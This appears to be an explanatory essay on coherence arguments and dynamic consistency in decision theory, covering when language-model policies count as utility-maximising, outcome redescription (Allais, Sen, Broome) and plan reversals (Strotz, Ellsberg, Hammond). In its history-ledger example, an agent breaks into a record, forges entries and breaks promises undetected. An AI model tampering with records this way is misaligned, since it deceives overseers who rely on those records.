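With *deterministic decoding*, the model always picks the same token after the same sequence, usually the one with the highest probability. This is an ordinary policy in a tree, so it meets the strict criterion even if the model produces gibberish, and the commenter's claim holds. For example, a model might name Canberra as Australia's capital under one phrasing of the question and Sydney under another. The two complete sequences begin with different questions, so they are different final states, and each can have the highest utility available from its starting point.

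Most models instead pick tokens at random, using probabilities they compute for every token in their vocabulary. The commenter suspected that the result also covers such policies, but had not worked through the mathematics. It doesn't cover them if we require exact optimality. A policy that randomizes between two tokens is optimal only if both have equal value. If every token has some chance of appearing, all tokens must therefore have equal value after every sequence. Working back from the ends, we find that all complete sequences that can follow a given prompt must have equal utility. With a single prompt, the utility function is then constant, so every such model fails the weak criterion. With several prompts, we could assign different utilities to different prompts, but the model doesn't choose its prompt, so these differences wouldn't explain any of its behaviour.

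A small change in the sampling settings can make a model that fails this test pass it. Many systems exclude the least probable tokens before picking one at random. We can then assign each complete sequence a utility of minus the number of excluded tokens it contains. The permitted tokens are equally good and the excluded ones are worse, so the model is exactly optimal for a utility function that isn't constant. Because the underlying probabilities are the same at both settings, the test result is weak evidence about the model's goals.

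### Optimality with a bonus for randomness

Researchers who train language models often use *soft* or *entropy-regularised* optimality, which allows random choices. A soft-optimal agent maximises expected utility plus a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the options. It favours better options but still gives some probability to worse ones.

Under this definition the commenter's claim holds again. Let p(y) be the probability that the model produces the complete sequence y after a given prompt, and let the utility of y be the logarithm of that probability:

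u(y) = log p(y).

Now consider any policy, and write q(y) for the probability that it produces y. If the entropy bonus has a weight of 1, the policy's total score is

Σ q(y) log p(y) − Σ q(y) log q(y) = −Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)].

The first sum is the expected utility, and the second, with its minus sign, is the entropy. The sum on the right is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two policies. It is zero if they give every sequence the same probability and positive otherwise. The model's own policy therefore scores 0 and every different policy scores less. The same calculation works from any partial sequence, except that every score shifts by the same constant.

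Suppose a model writes two tokens, each either *a* or *b*. It starts with *a* 70 per cent of the time. After *a* it writes another *a* 90 per cent of the time, and after *b* it is equally likely to write either token. The probabilities of the four sequences are therefore 0.63 for *aa*, 0.07 for *ab*, and 0.15 each for *ba* and *bb*. If we use the logarithms of these probabilities as utilities, the soft-optimal policy gives each sequence the same probability as the model does. It also starts with *a* as often as the model does, with probability 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.7.

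*Direct Value Optimization* (2025) proves a closely related result, that a language model in this setting represents an optimal *soft Q-function* under some reward. A soft Q-function gives the value of each action in each state, including future entropy bonuses, and the model's raw scores for the next token serve as these values. The proof assigns reward to individual tokens, but in a tree we can move all of it to the complete sequence, so restricting utility to final states would not exclude any model.

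Ruling out constant utility functions doesn't help much either. For a single prompt, the only soft-optimal policy under a constant utility function is the one that gives every complete sequence the same probability. Every other policy that gives each token nonzero probability still passes.

In training, developers often replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* uses such a penalty, with weight β. The utility function that fits a model is then β times the logarithm of p(y)/p₀(y), where p₀ is the reference model's probability. For a single prompt, this is constant only if the two models are identical. So only the reference model fails, and any change to it, sensible or not, would make it pass.

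The commenter suggested looking for a different environment, perhaps one whose states come from a model of the world rather than the raw sequence. Different sequences could then lead to the same state, and a model could contradict itself.

### When the goal is fixed beforehand

A policy can still make a detectable mistake in a tree if we fix its goal before looking at its choices. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, give the example of a mountain race. A runner first chooses between a ridge and a forest, and each trail then forks. On the ridge, one fork leads quickly to the finish and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both forks lead to the finish, but more slowly. A fast finish always counts as a success, a slow finish counts as one with probability ¾, and ending in the chasm never does.

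Suppose the runner first chooses at random at every fork, and we then build a policy that makes each choice as often as it occurred among the successful runs that reached that fork. Random choices succeed half the time on the ridge and three quarters of the time in the forest, so the policy takes the ridge 40 per cent of the time and the forest 60 per cent. Once on the ridge, the policy always takes the fork to the finish, since the other fork never succeeds. It therefore takes the ridge less often because random choices fail more often there, even though its own choices on the ridge always succeed.

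Karwowski and Douglas call this incoherence. They measure it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the one the agent would follow if it took its own future behaviour into account, computed at each state and weighted by how often the agent gets there. Given the runner's later choice, the ridge succeeds with probability 1 and the forest with probability ¾. A runner who chooses in proportion to these probabilities takes the ridge 4/7 of the time, or about 57 per cent. That policy is coherent in their sense, but it isn't the best one, since a runner who always took the ridge and then the right fork would always succeed.

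Their test can fail a policy in a tree because it takes the rewards as given. If we were free to choose the utilities afterwards, we could explain even the choices of a runner who always took the forest and would have chosen the safe fork on the ridge. We would only need to suppose that the runner preferred a slow finish through the trees to a fast one over the ridge, as some runners do.

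## When do two paths lead to the same outcome?

Whether an environment is a tree depends on how we describe its outcomes. Suppose an agent picks one of two rooms and then one of two envelopes in that room. If we treat each of the four envelopes as a separate outcome, the environment is a tree and every policy passes both criteria. Now suppose each room has one envelope with $10 and one with $5, and utility may depend only on the money. Paths through different rooms can then lead to the same outcome, and the four policies that would take $10 in one room and $5 in the other fail both criteria.

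The rooms and envelopes are the same in both cases. If final states are grouped into kinds, such as sums of money, the utility function must give every state in a group the same value. This has the same effect as letting the paths to those states merge. Splitting outcomes has the opposite effect. In the extreme case, each state records its whole history, so no two paths reach the same state and every environment is a tree.

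### Textbook trees that repeat their outcomes

Decision theorists often draw problems as trees. These trees can still expose inconsistent choices, because the same outcome appears at more than one end point. The French economist Allais devised a famous case in 1953. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) presents it using an urn of 100 numbered balls. A person chooses between Safe 1 and Risky 1, then between Safe 2 and Risky 2. The prizes are in millions of francs.

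| Gamble | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Risky 1 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Safe 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Risky 2 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

A tree of these gambles has twelve end points but only three different prizes. Within each choice, both gambles pay the same on balls 12–100, so those balls cancel out. In both choices, the safe gamble therefore has the higher expected utility exactly when

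0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

Allais thought it reasonable to choose Safe 1, which guarantees a large prize, and then Risky 2, because in the second choice the chances of winning nothing are almost equal and Risky 2 offers the larger prize. These choices require the same inequality to point in opposite directions, so both can be optimal only if its two sides are equal, as they are when the prizes 0, 100 and 500 have utilities 0, 10 and 11. The pattern therefore passes the weak criterion but fails the strict one. If each of the twelve end points could have its own utility, the utilities in one choice would not constrain those in the other, and every pattern would pass the strict criterion.

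One defence of Allais's choices counts "0 with regret" and "0" as different outcomes. Someone who takes Risky 1 and draws ball 11 regrets giving up a certain 100 million. If she draws it after taking Risky 2, she feels less regret, since most of the other balls would have paid her nothing under either gamble. Suppose "0 with regret" has a utility of −50, "0" has a utility of 0, and prizes of 100 and 500 million have utilities of 15 and 20. Safe 1 is then worth 15 and Risky 1 is worth 14.85, while Safe 2 is worth 1.65 and Risky 2 is worth 2, so Allais's choices maximise expected utility.

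The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that if nothing limits how we interpret outcomes, we can always interpret them in a way that satisfies the axioms, but then "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". He was right, and his point doesn't depend on regret. If we label each option with the occasion on which it is available, any pattern of choices passes, just as every robot in the two-room building passed once we counted its route as part of the outcome.

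People do feel regret, but Baccelli and Mongin reply that the defence is incomplete, because someone who takes Safe 1 and draws ball 5 has missed 500 million and should regret that too. If regret depends on what the other gamble would have paid on the same ball, the possible regrets are identical in the two choices. A person who minimises her largest possible regret will therefore take both safe gambles or both risky ones. Theories of disappointment, which compare a prize with the other prizes the same gamble might have paid, can produce Allais's choices, but only by letting balls 12–100 affect the decision, which violates the axiom that the defence was supposed to save.

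### Sen's polite guest

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He questions, for example, the *contraction condition*, under which someone who chooses an option from a menu should still choose it after some of the other options are removed.

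Sen imagines a guest who takes the middle-sized slice when there are three slices of cake, but takes the small slice when only the small and middle-sized ones are left. She violates the condition, yet both times she is politely leaving the largest slice for somebody else. In another of his examples, a person accepts an invitation to tea when the alternative is staying at home, but declines the same tea when the host also offers cocaine, because the person has learned something about the host from the offer.

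We could add what mattered to the guest to these descriptions, but the contraction condition would then no longer apply to her choices. She would be choosing between "the largest slice" and "the second-largest slice", and the middle-sized slice changes from the second-largest to the largest when the menu shrinks, so the smaller menu isn't part of the larger one. Baccelli and Mongin find the same weakness in a formal theory by Bossert and Suzumura (2009), which removes the options that a norm forbids and then tests the choice among the rest. Politeness forbids the middle-sized slice when it is the largest on the table, so the revised condition doesn't apply to the guest's choice of the small one.

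This supports Sen's claim that choices alone can't show whether a chooser is inconsistent. The contraction condition is still useful, because it can be violated once we fix what the chooser cares about. If the guest cares only about the size of her slice, she violates it. We can also test the claim that she is being polite, which we couldn't do with a label that applies to only one occasion. If we add a fourth, even larger slice, a guest who always takes the second-largest should take the slice that was largest before. If she takes the smallest instead, this rule of politeness doesn't explain her choices.

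### Maurice stays at home

The philosopher John Broome raised the same problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991), with an example that Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, examines in detail. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences are circular. Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home after refusing to go mountaineering, but not if he had only refused Rome. If we distinguish these two ways of staying at home, the circle becomes a ranking:

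home after refusing Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home after refusing mountaineering.

If any difference can split an outcome, we can break every circle in this way, and a ban on circular preferences rules nothing out. Broome proposes two remedies, each of which is a way of grouping final states. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could keep the detailed outcomes and require people to be indifferent between them when nothing justifies a preference. If the fear of looking like a coward doesn't justify a preference, then under either remedy both ways of staying at home have the same utility, and Maurice's preferences are circular again.

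In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) uses the example against *moderate Humeanism*, the view that any preference is rational as long as it fits with the person's other preferences. A moderate Humean can't require indifference between the two ways of staying at home, because that would condemn a preference regardless of the person's other preferences. Maurice will never have to choose between the two, since they belong to different menus, so none of his choices could contradict the preference that his ranking needs. Broome concludes that the Humean must accept that "rationality does not constrain practical preferences", the ones that can show up in actual choices.

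The philosopher James Dreier thinks this is too much to ask of Maurice. He would ask Maurice whether it matters to him which trip he turns down when he stays at home. Dreier thinks Maurice's preferences are irrational if he hadn't noticed the circle, but rational if he imagines staying at home after refusing Rome and prefers that to going mountaineering.

Mamou replies with the case of Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences for a different reason. Going to Rome makes her homesick, but only when she could have stayed at home. In her case, the outcome to split is the trip to Rome, so she needn't share Maurice's imagined preference, even though her choices make as much sense as his. We could repair Dreier's test by asking each person about the outcome they split. Mamou objects that people would then have to make every such imaginary comparison before they could claim to be rational.

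Asking can also fail because the agent may be unable to answer. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that someone who makes Allais's choices could say whether she distinguishes "0 with regret" from "0", because the theorist constructed that distinction. They still prefer to rely on the agent's actual preferences where possible. Maurice may not have made his choices for a reason that could justify them.

Mamou argues that choosing a description comes before decision theory. Anyone who describes a choice assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can defend the description with three outcomes or the one with four, but not both at once, and decision theory can be used to judge him only relative to the one he adopts. This defends the moderate Humean against Broome by moving the problem outside decision theory. An observer who wants to know whether Maurice is coherent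 still needs a way to choose between the descriptions, and Mamou calls for a new theory to provide one.

### How much detail can a theory use?

Detailed outcomes also cause trouble in decision theory. Leonard Savage's theorem derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts. Each outcome has to include everything that affects its value, such as "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But the theorem also requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out, these include an act that yields "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. More detail makes the axioms more plausible but forces the agent to rank more acts that make no sense, although Dreier doubts that this matters much.

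The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would keep both the detailed outcomes and the rule of maximising expected utility, and constrain the utility function instead. In the envelope example, this could mean that the utility of an outcome is the value of the money plus the value of the room it came from. Utility then depends on the agent's path, so no two final states have to be equally good. But the value of the room is the same whichever envelope the agent takes there, so it can't explain taking $10 in one room and $5 in the other. The four policies that do this still fail the strict criterion. They pass the weak one, because an agent could be indifferent to the money and prefer one of the rooms.

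### States and trajectories

Richard Ngo's essay *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) applies the problem to artificial agents. It distinguishes preferences over *world-states*, which are snapshots of the universe at one moment, from preferences over *world-trajectories*, which are complete histories. Suppose a traveller pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco. If she has preferences only over states, and could have stayed where she was, she seems to have spent $150 for nothing, but if she has preferences over trajectories, she may like going round in a circle.

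Ngo argues that we can't just require agents to care only about states, because this excludes reasonable goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No single state shows whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier years may be missing or false. Rohin Shah gave Ngo another example, a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. Ngo knows of no coherence theorem that rules out such goals.

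Assuming that an agent cares only about states may still not make it possible to prove her incoherent. When the traveller gets back to San Francisco, she is older and has new memories, so she isn't in quite the state she left. If those differences count, no series of choices can show that she is incoherent. We normally ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call him inconsistent, even though he now remembers refusing. But a theorem about coherence doesn't specify which details an agent must ignore.

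Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict how real agents behave, and instead talk about *goal-directedness*, which is explicitly a matter of judgement. He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, but he stood by the broad argument.

His argument shows that coherence theorems don't supply a description of outcomes, though something else might. Grace answers this kind of objection by saying that coherence arguments describe incentives. An agent has reason to reform its incoherent preferences, its makers have reason to remove them, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. These pressures depend on what somebody counts as a gain or a loss. A company that pays the traveller's fares loses $150 on every lap, however much she values her new memories. We might therefore expect agents that depend on such a company to become coherent about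 money, but this pressure gives us no reason to expect coherence about things that nobody counts as gains or losses.

### A ledger that someone can change

Steven Byrnes considered an even finer description of outcomes in his exchange with John Wentworth about the toy coherence theorem. The laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the world in 2050 would, in principle, reveal everything that happened earlier. So someone who prefers never to use her little finger could be described as having an absurdly complicated preference about the speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. Byrnes thinks this is an irrelevant technicality. As far as anyone can measure, many paths lead to the same end point.

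Byrnes gives the example of an agent that cares about what a history ledger will contain in 25 years. If the agent can break into the ledger, it can do whatever it likes until then and change the entries at the end. If nobody can ever change the entries, Byrnes thinks we shouldn't describe this as a preference about the distant future. In that case, the ledger is a way to build an agent that cares about its path.

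In an example with two decisions, the agent first keeps or breaks a promise, and the ledger records which. The agent then either leaves the entry alone or reverses it.

| What the agent did | Entry if it leaves the ledger alone | Entry if it changes the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the promise | "kept" | "broken" |
| Broke the promise | "broken" | "kept" |

If the ledger is sealed, the agent makes only the first decision, so there are two policies, and both pass. If the agent can change the ledger, there are eight policies, and four of them fail when utility depends only on the final entry. One of the four is the policy of an agent that keeps its promise and would never falsify a record. This agent ends with "kept" after keeping the promise and would end with "broken" after breaking it, though both entries are available each time. An agent that breaks its promise and forges the entry can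 pass, as long as it would leave a true entry of "kept" alone. The honest agent fails despite having a perfectly good goal, because that goal concerns promises and true records, and the utility function depends only on the final entry.

### What the agent can't observe

Wentworth replied to Byrnes that no real agent observes the full state. This limits which policies are possible, because a robot can't base its choices on the speed of a molecule it can't detect, but it doesn't limit the utility functions an observer can invent afterwards.

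Suppose a robot chooses between two rooms and then between two doors, and each of the four doors leads to a different dock. The rooms look identical and the robot can't remember which one it chose, so it must follow the same rule in both. This leaves four policies instead of eight. All four still pass, because the environment is still a tree. Limited observation makes the test harder only if the robot's goal is also limited to what it can represent.

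Another commenter in the same exchange suggested why this might be true of real agents. Tiny differences in the world may mean that no two paths lead to exactly the same outcome, but any usable model of the world leaves out most of these differences, so different paths lead to the same state in the model. If an agent's goals refer to things in its model, we can use the model to decide which outcomes to group.

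An agent that remembers its path has part of its history in its model, and Ngo thinks those memories should count as part of the state. Otherwise, an agent that left a good place for a bad one to learn something, then returned, would look incoherent even if the information justified the move.

### Finding independent reasons for a description

A coherence test always applies to an agent's choices together with a description of their outcomes. If we choose the description after seeing the choices, we can split outcomes into finer ones until the agent passes, and we can often group them until it fails. So the description needs support from something other than those choices.

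Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between policies for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, most preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certainty that 400 would. Mamou notes that these choices are inconsistent only if being saved and not dying are the same outcome. That assumption is easy to defend here, because 200 people live and 400 die under both wordings of the certain option.

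It is harder to say whether Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome, but his explanation predicts a choice he hasn't made yet. Suppose he can go mountaineering or stay at home, and nobody will ever find out that he could have gone. Staying at home would no longer make him look like a coward, so by his own ranking he should stay. If he goes mountaineering anyway, his explanation was wrong.

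## When can dynamic consistency fail?

Maurice's explanation could turn out to be wrong because it predicted a choice he hadn't made yet. Dynamic consistency similarly tests a choice against the agent's own earlier plan or preference.

A *contingent plan* specifies what to do in each situation that might arise. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call an agent dynamically consistent if the plan it liked best beforehand is still best when one of those situations arises. They compare the plan only with alternatives that give the same results in every other situation. Without this restriction, anyone who spreads a fixed budget over several bets would count as dynamically inconsistent, because once she knows which bet has won, she would rather have put all her money on it.

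Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, use a condition that applies to every pair of plans. If two plans have the same results today, and the agent will prefer the first tomorrow whatever it learns overnight, then it must prefer the first today.

### A policy alone always passes

Dynamic consistency is vacuous if an observer knows only an agent's policy. A policy already gives an action in every state, so the observer can always assume the agent planned to follow it. For example, the robot that goes to dock X from the west room and to dock Y from the east room fails the weak criterion, but it may have planned to do that.

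The economist Peter Hammond (2022) makes this point about behaviour in general in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*. In his account, an agent may form a new plan at every decision and carry out only the first move of each plan before it can revise again. Plans formed at different times typically conflict, but the agent's actual behaviour is "dynamically consistent by construction".

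To find a violation, we need a separate record of the agent's earlier plan or preference, such as a statement or a choice it made when it could commit in advance. We also need a choice made after time has passed or information has arrived, when the agent is free to depart from the plan.

### Consequentialism and time invariance

Dynamic consistency is easy to confuse with *consequentialism*, which in this literature means that only outcomes that are still possible can affect the agent's later preferences (Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort, 2009, *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*). An agent that meets this condition can still abandon its plans, and another agent might keep its plans because it cares about outcomes that are no longer possible.

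*Time invariance* means that an agent ranks delayed rewards the same way on every date. If it prefers $110 in eleven days to $100 in ten, it will have the same preference tomorrow, with the delays counted from tomorrow. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes this condition from consistency over time and from *stationarity*, which means that adding the same delay to both rewards never changes how the agent ranks them today. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, note that time invariance and stationarity together imply consistency, but a consistent agent need not satisfy either.

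Suppose a couple make decisions by adding up how much each of them values a reward. For each day of delay, one partner multiplies its value by 0.9 and the other by 0.5. On Monday they compare $100 on Tuesday with $135 on Wednesday:

- $100 on Tuesday is worth 100 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 140.
- $135 on Wednesday is worth 135 × (0.81 + 0.25) = 143.1.

They plan to wait. If they count delays afresh on Tuesday, the $100 is worth 200 and the $135 is worth 189, so they take the $100 and break their plan. If they keep using Monday's weights, they wait as planned. This makes them consistent but not time invariant, because on Monday they would have taken $100 at once over $135 a day later. Millner and Heal argue that a society whose members discount differently can be consistent in this way, provided it gives up time invariance.

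### A reward that becomes immediate

In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz studied how people's plans change merely because time passes. A simple model of this *present bias* is an agent that counts an immediate reward in full and multiplies the value of every later reward by 0.7. On day 0, it compares $100 on day 10 with $110 on day 11. It values them at 70 and 77, so it plans to wait. On day 10, the $100 is immediate and worth 100, while the $110 is still worth 77, so the agent takes the $100, although it has learned nothing new. It uses the same rule every day, so it satisfies time invariance even though it breaks its plan.

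An agent with only one decision date has no earlier choice to reverse. It chooses the $110 if it must make a binding choice on day 0, and the $100 if it first hears of the offer on day 10.

Asking the agent again on a later date may not reveal the bias. On day 5, both rewards are still in the future, so the agent again values them at 70 and 77 and makes the same choice. Even on day 10, if the later reward were $150, the agent would value it at 105 and would still wait. The reversal appears only if the later reward is between $100 and about $143, so an observer could easily choose other sums and miss the bias.

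An agent that multiplied a reward's value by 0.7 for each day of delay would never reverse its preference. On day 10, it would value the $100 at 100 and the $110 at 77. On day 0, both values would be smaller by the same factor, so it would prefer the $100 on both days. Strotz concluded that if discounting depends only on the length of the delay, it is consistent only when the rate is constant.

Discounting can also be consistent if it varies with the state and the action. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derives such a discount factor from axioms for artificial agents that include dynamic consistency. The factor can exceed 1 for a while, so that later rewards count for more. The derivation also assumes that preferences don't depend on the date or on the agent's history. If history does matter, the paper proposes including the relevant part of it in the state.

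### A choice before or after a lottery

Suppose an agent enters a lottery that gives it a 25 per cent chance of continuing. If it continues, it can choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Before the lottery, this is a choice between a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of $4,000.

An agent that maximises expected utility ranks these options the same way before and after the lottery, because the lottery divides both expected utilities by four. Many people instead take the $3,000 when it is certain but prefer the larger prize when both chances are small, a pattern economists call the *common-ratio effect*. One way to model it is to multiply each prize by a weight that depends on its probability. The weights here are 1 for certainty, 0.70 for 80 per cent, 0.30 for 25 per cent and 0.26 for 20 per cent.

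| Option | Value before the lottery | Value after getting through |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 0.30 × 3,000 = 900 | 1 × 3,000 = 3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.26 × 4,000 = 1,040 | 0.70 × 4,000 = 2,800 |

If the choice comes after the lottery, the agent plans to gamble on the $4,000, then takes the $3,000 once it gets through. If it must choose before the lottery and can't change its mind later, it picks the gamble. Both arrangements offer the same overall chances of the same prizes, but only the first can reveal an inconsistency.

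Dynamic consistency matters for theories as well as for individual agents. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, notes that there were already well over ten alternatives to expected utility. Sarin and Wakker (1998) describe consistency over time as a significant argument for expected utility, because an agent that maximises it does what it plans, while naive use of the alternatives leads to inconsistent behaviour.

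### Ellsberg's urn

Information can also cause a reversal when the agent doesn't know the probabilities. Hanany and Klibanoff use a version of Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem. An urn contains 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent bets on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn.

Many people would rather bet on black than on red. If both bets also pay when the ball is yellow, they switch to red, because "red or yellow" covers exactly 80 balls. They are avoiding *ambiguity*, or unknown probabilities. Hanany and Klibanoff model such people with a set of probability distributions. In every distribution, black has probability 1/3, red can have any probability from 1/4 to 5/12, and yellow has the rest. The agent values a bet at its lowest probability of winning across the set.

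Now suppose, before betting, the agent learns whether the ball is yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. The probability of black is then between 4/9 and 4/7, and the probability of red is between 3/7 and 5/9.

| Bet | Lowest probability of winning beforehand | After learning that the ball isn't yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Black, and yellow pays nothing | 1/3 | 4/9 |
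| Red, and yellow pays nothing | 1/4 | 3/7 |
| Black, and yellow also pays | 7/12 | 4/9 |
| Red, and yellow also pays | 2/3 | 3/7 |

When yellow also pays, the agent plans to bet on red but switches to black after learning that the ball isn't yellow. Before the agent learns this, the uncertainty about red and the uncertainty about yellow cancel out, because one fewer red ball means one more yellow ball. Afterwards, yellow no longer offsets the uncertainty about red.

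If nobody tells the agent whether the ball is yellow, it makes only one choice and has no chance to reverse it. If the agent does learn this, it still doesn't reverse when yellow pays nothing, because it prefers black both before and after learning. An observer can therefore detect the inconsistency only if the agent gets the information and yellow pays.

A different rule for updating beliefs wouldn't help an agent that ignores what might have happened. Once it knows that the ball isn't yellow, its remaining options are the same whether or not yellow would have paid, so it must make the same bet in both cases. It originally preferred a different bet in each case, so it has to break at least one of its plans.

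People violate these conditions in experiments. Dominiak and colleagues found that their subjects followed consequentialism more often than dynamic consistency. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020) reports choices people made before and after receiving a signal about a similar urn. Most people who were neutral about ambiguity satisfied both conditions, while most who were averse to it violated at least one.

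### Hammond's theorem

In 1988 Hammond showed how conditions on behaviour in decision trees lead to the main axioms of expected utility. His trees can contain decisions, lotteries with known probabilities and events with unknown probabilities. He requires the agent to treat what remains of a tree as a new tree. He also requires the outcomes it chooses to depend only on which outcomes are available, not on the order in which the tree presents them. The philosopher Edward McClennen discusses this stronger form of consequentialism in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) and quotes Hammond's conclusion that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant".

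An example from the statistician Leonard Savage shows the appeal of the requirement. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio, for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio. The outcomes are the same whether he chooses the radio with the car or afterwards, so he concludes he was about to make a mistake.

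Hammond's conditions also rule out circular preferences. The pizza eater prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose he picks onion when all three are on offer. We can build a tree in which he first either takes pineapple or goes on to choose between onion and mushroom. If he goes on, he takes mushroom, so he can't end up with onion. But the tree offers the same three pizzas, so the conditions require him to end up with onion. If he had picked pineapple or mushroom instead, we could build a similar tree in which the later choice is between that pizza and the one he prefers to it.

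The lottery example leads to the *independence axiom*, which says that an agent who prefers one gamble to another must keep that preference when both are mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome. Hammond's agent must make the same choice before the 25 per cent lottery as after it, because both arrangements offer the same overall gambles. It must also choose after the lottery as it would have without one. If it prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, it must therefore prefer a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 to a 20 per cent chance of $4,000.

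A similar tree with an uncertain event instead of the lottery gives the *sure-thing principle*. If two plans have the same results unless some event occurs, the agent must rank them as it would if it knew that the event had occurred. This rules out Ellsberg's pattern. By also assuming continuity, Hammond derives expected utility for lotteries with known probabilities.

The theorem requires us to allow every finite decision tree because each step of the proof uses trees built for particular outcomes and probabilities. If we allowed only trees in which the agent chooses once, at the start, both the pizza eater and the agent with the common-ratio pattern could satisfy Hammond's conditions. So if we have watched an agent in only a few trees, we can't use the theorem to conclude that it maximises expected utility.

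Hammond excludes decision trees in which a lottery leads to a choice with probability zero, because allowing them would give the trivial result that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. Suppose such a choice is between two outcomes. Either one leaves the overall gamble the same, so both must be acceptable. If the agent must also choose there as it would if it faced the same choice in a separate tree, it must be indifferent between the two outcomes, whatever they are.

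### Foreseeing a reversal

An agent whose preferences will change can respond in several ways. A *naive* chooser plans as if it will follow its current preferences, then changes its mind. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will want later and considers only plans it will carry out.

A sophisticated agent with present bias knows on day 0 that it will take the $100 on day 10, so it plans to. Its plan matches its choice, but on day 0 it would still rather have the $110 on day 11. It therefore passes the test if an observer asks what it expects to do, but fails if the observer asks what it would choose if it could bind itself. It would pay up to $7 on day 0 to bind itself, because it values the two rewards at $77 and $70 that day.

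Sophistication can also make an agent refuse free information. When yellow also pays, an agent that bets without learning whether the ball is yellow can bet on red, which it values at 2/3. The agent knows that if it learns this first, it will switch to black, which it now values at only 7/12, so it would rather not know. Critics count this against ambiguity theories. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that it results from trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are ambiguous. The agent's reasoning makes sense given that it will switch, but this doesn't explain why it should accept having preferences that change.

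### Remembering what might have happened

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina rejects Hammond's requirement that the agent treat the rest of a tree as a new tree. He argues that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility should let risks it has already borne affect its later preferences. In the lottery example, an agent that has got past the 75 per cent chance of getting nothing should still judge its options as parts of the original gambles, worth 900 and 1,040. It then gambles on the $4,000 as planned, although it would take the $3,000 if offered the same options without a lottery.

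McClennen's *resolute* chooser also sticks to its plan, and does so because it adopted the plan, even if it would choose differently when facing the same options without one. Machina and McClennen both reject the idea that only the remaining options matter, so both of their accounts allow the common-ratio pattern without reversals.

But if we define an agent's later preferences as whatever carries out its original plan, dynamic consistency is vacuous again, because every ranking of plans satisfies it. An observer can still test Machina's description by offering the agent a choice between $3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, once with no earlier lottery and once after the agent has got through one. If the agent takes the $3,000 both times, its past risks don't affect its choices in the way he describes.

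Hanany and Klibanoff apply a similar idea to the urn. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, their agent keeps and updates only some of the distributions in its set, depending on its plan. It can keep those that give black a probability of at least 1/2 if yellow pays nothing, or at most 1/2 if yellow pays. Its choice then matches its plan in both cases.

In this example, the agent could pass in both cases by keeping only the distribution that gives black and red equal chances. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this fails once they add an option that pays 19/36 if the ball is black or red and the same as the other bets if it is yellow. The agent's original plans don't change, but to carry them out it must now give black a probability of at least 19/36 in one case and at most 17/36 in the other. No single belief satisfies both requirements, so the update has to depend on the choice the agent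 faced.

Epstein and Schneider describe a related approach by the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, in which the agent updates its beliefs by reference to the plan that was best at the start. The agent therefore carries out that plan in almost every future. It can still rank other pairs of plans inconsistently, and an observer who checked only the chosen plan would miss this.

### When a set of probabilities is consistent

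Epstein and Schneider keep consequentialism and instead ask which sets of probability distributions are dynamically consistent. Their answer applies when information arrives in a fixed order, such as learning first whether the ball is yellow and then its exact colour.

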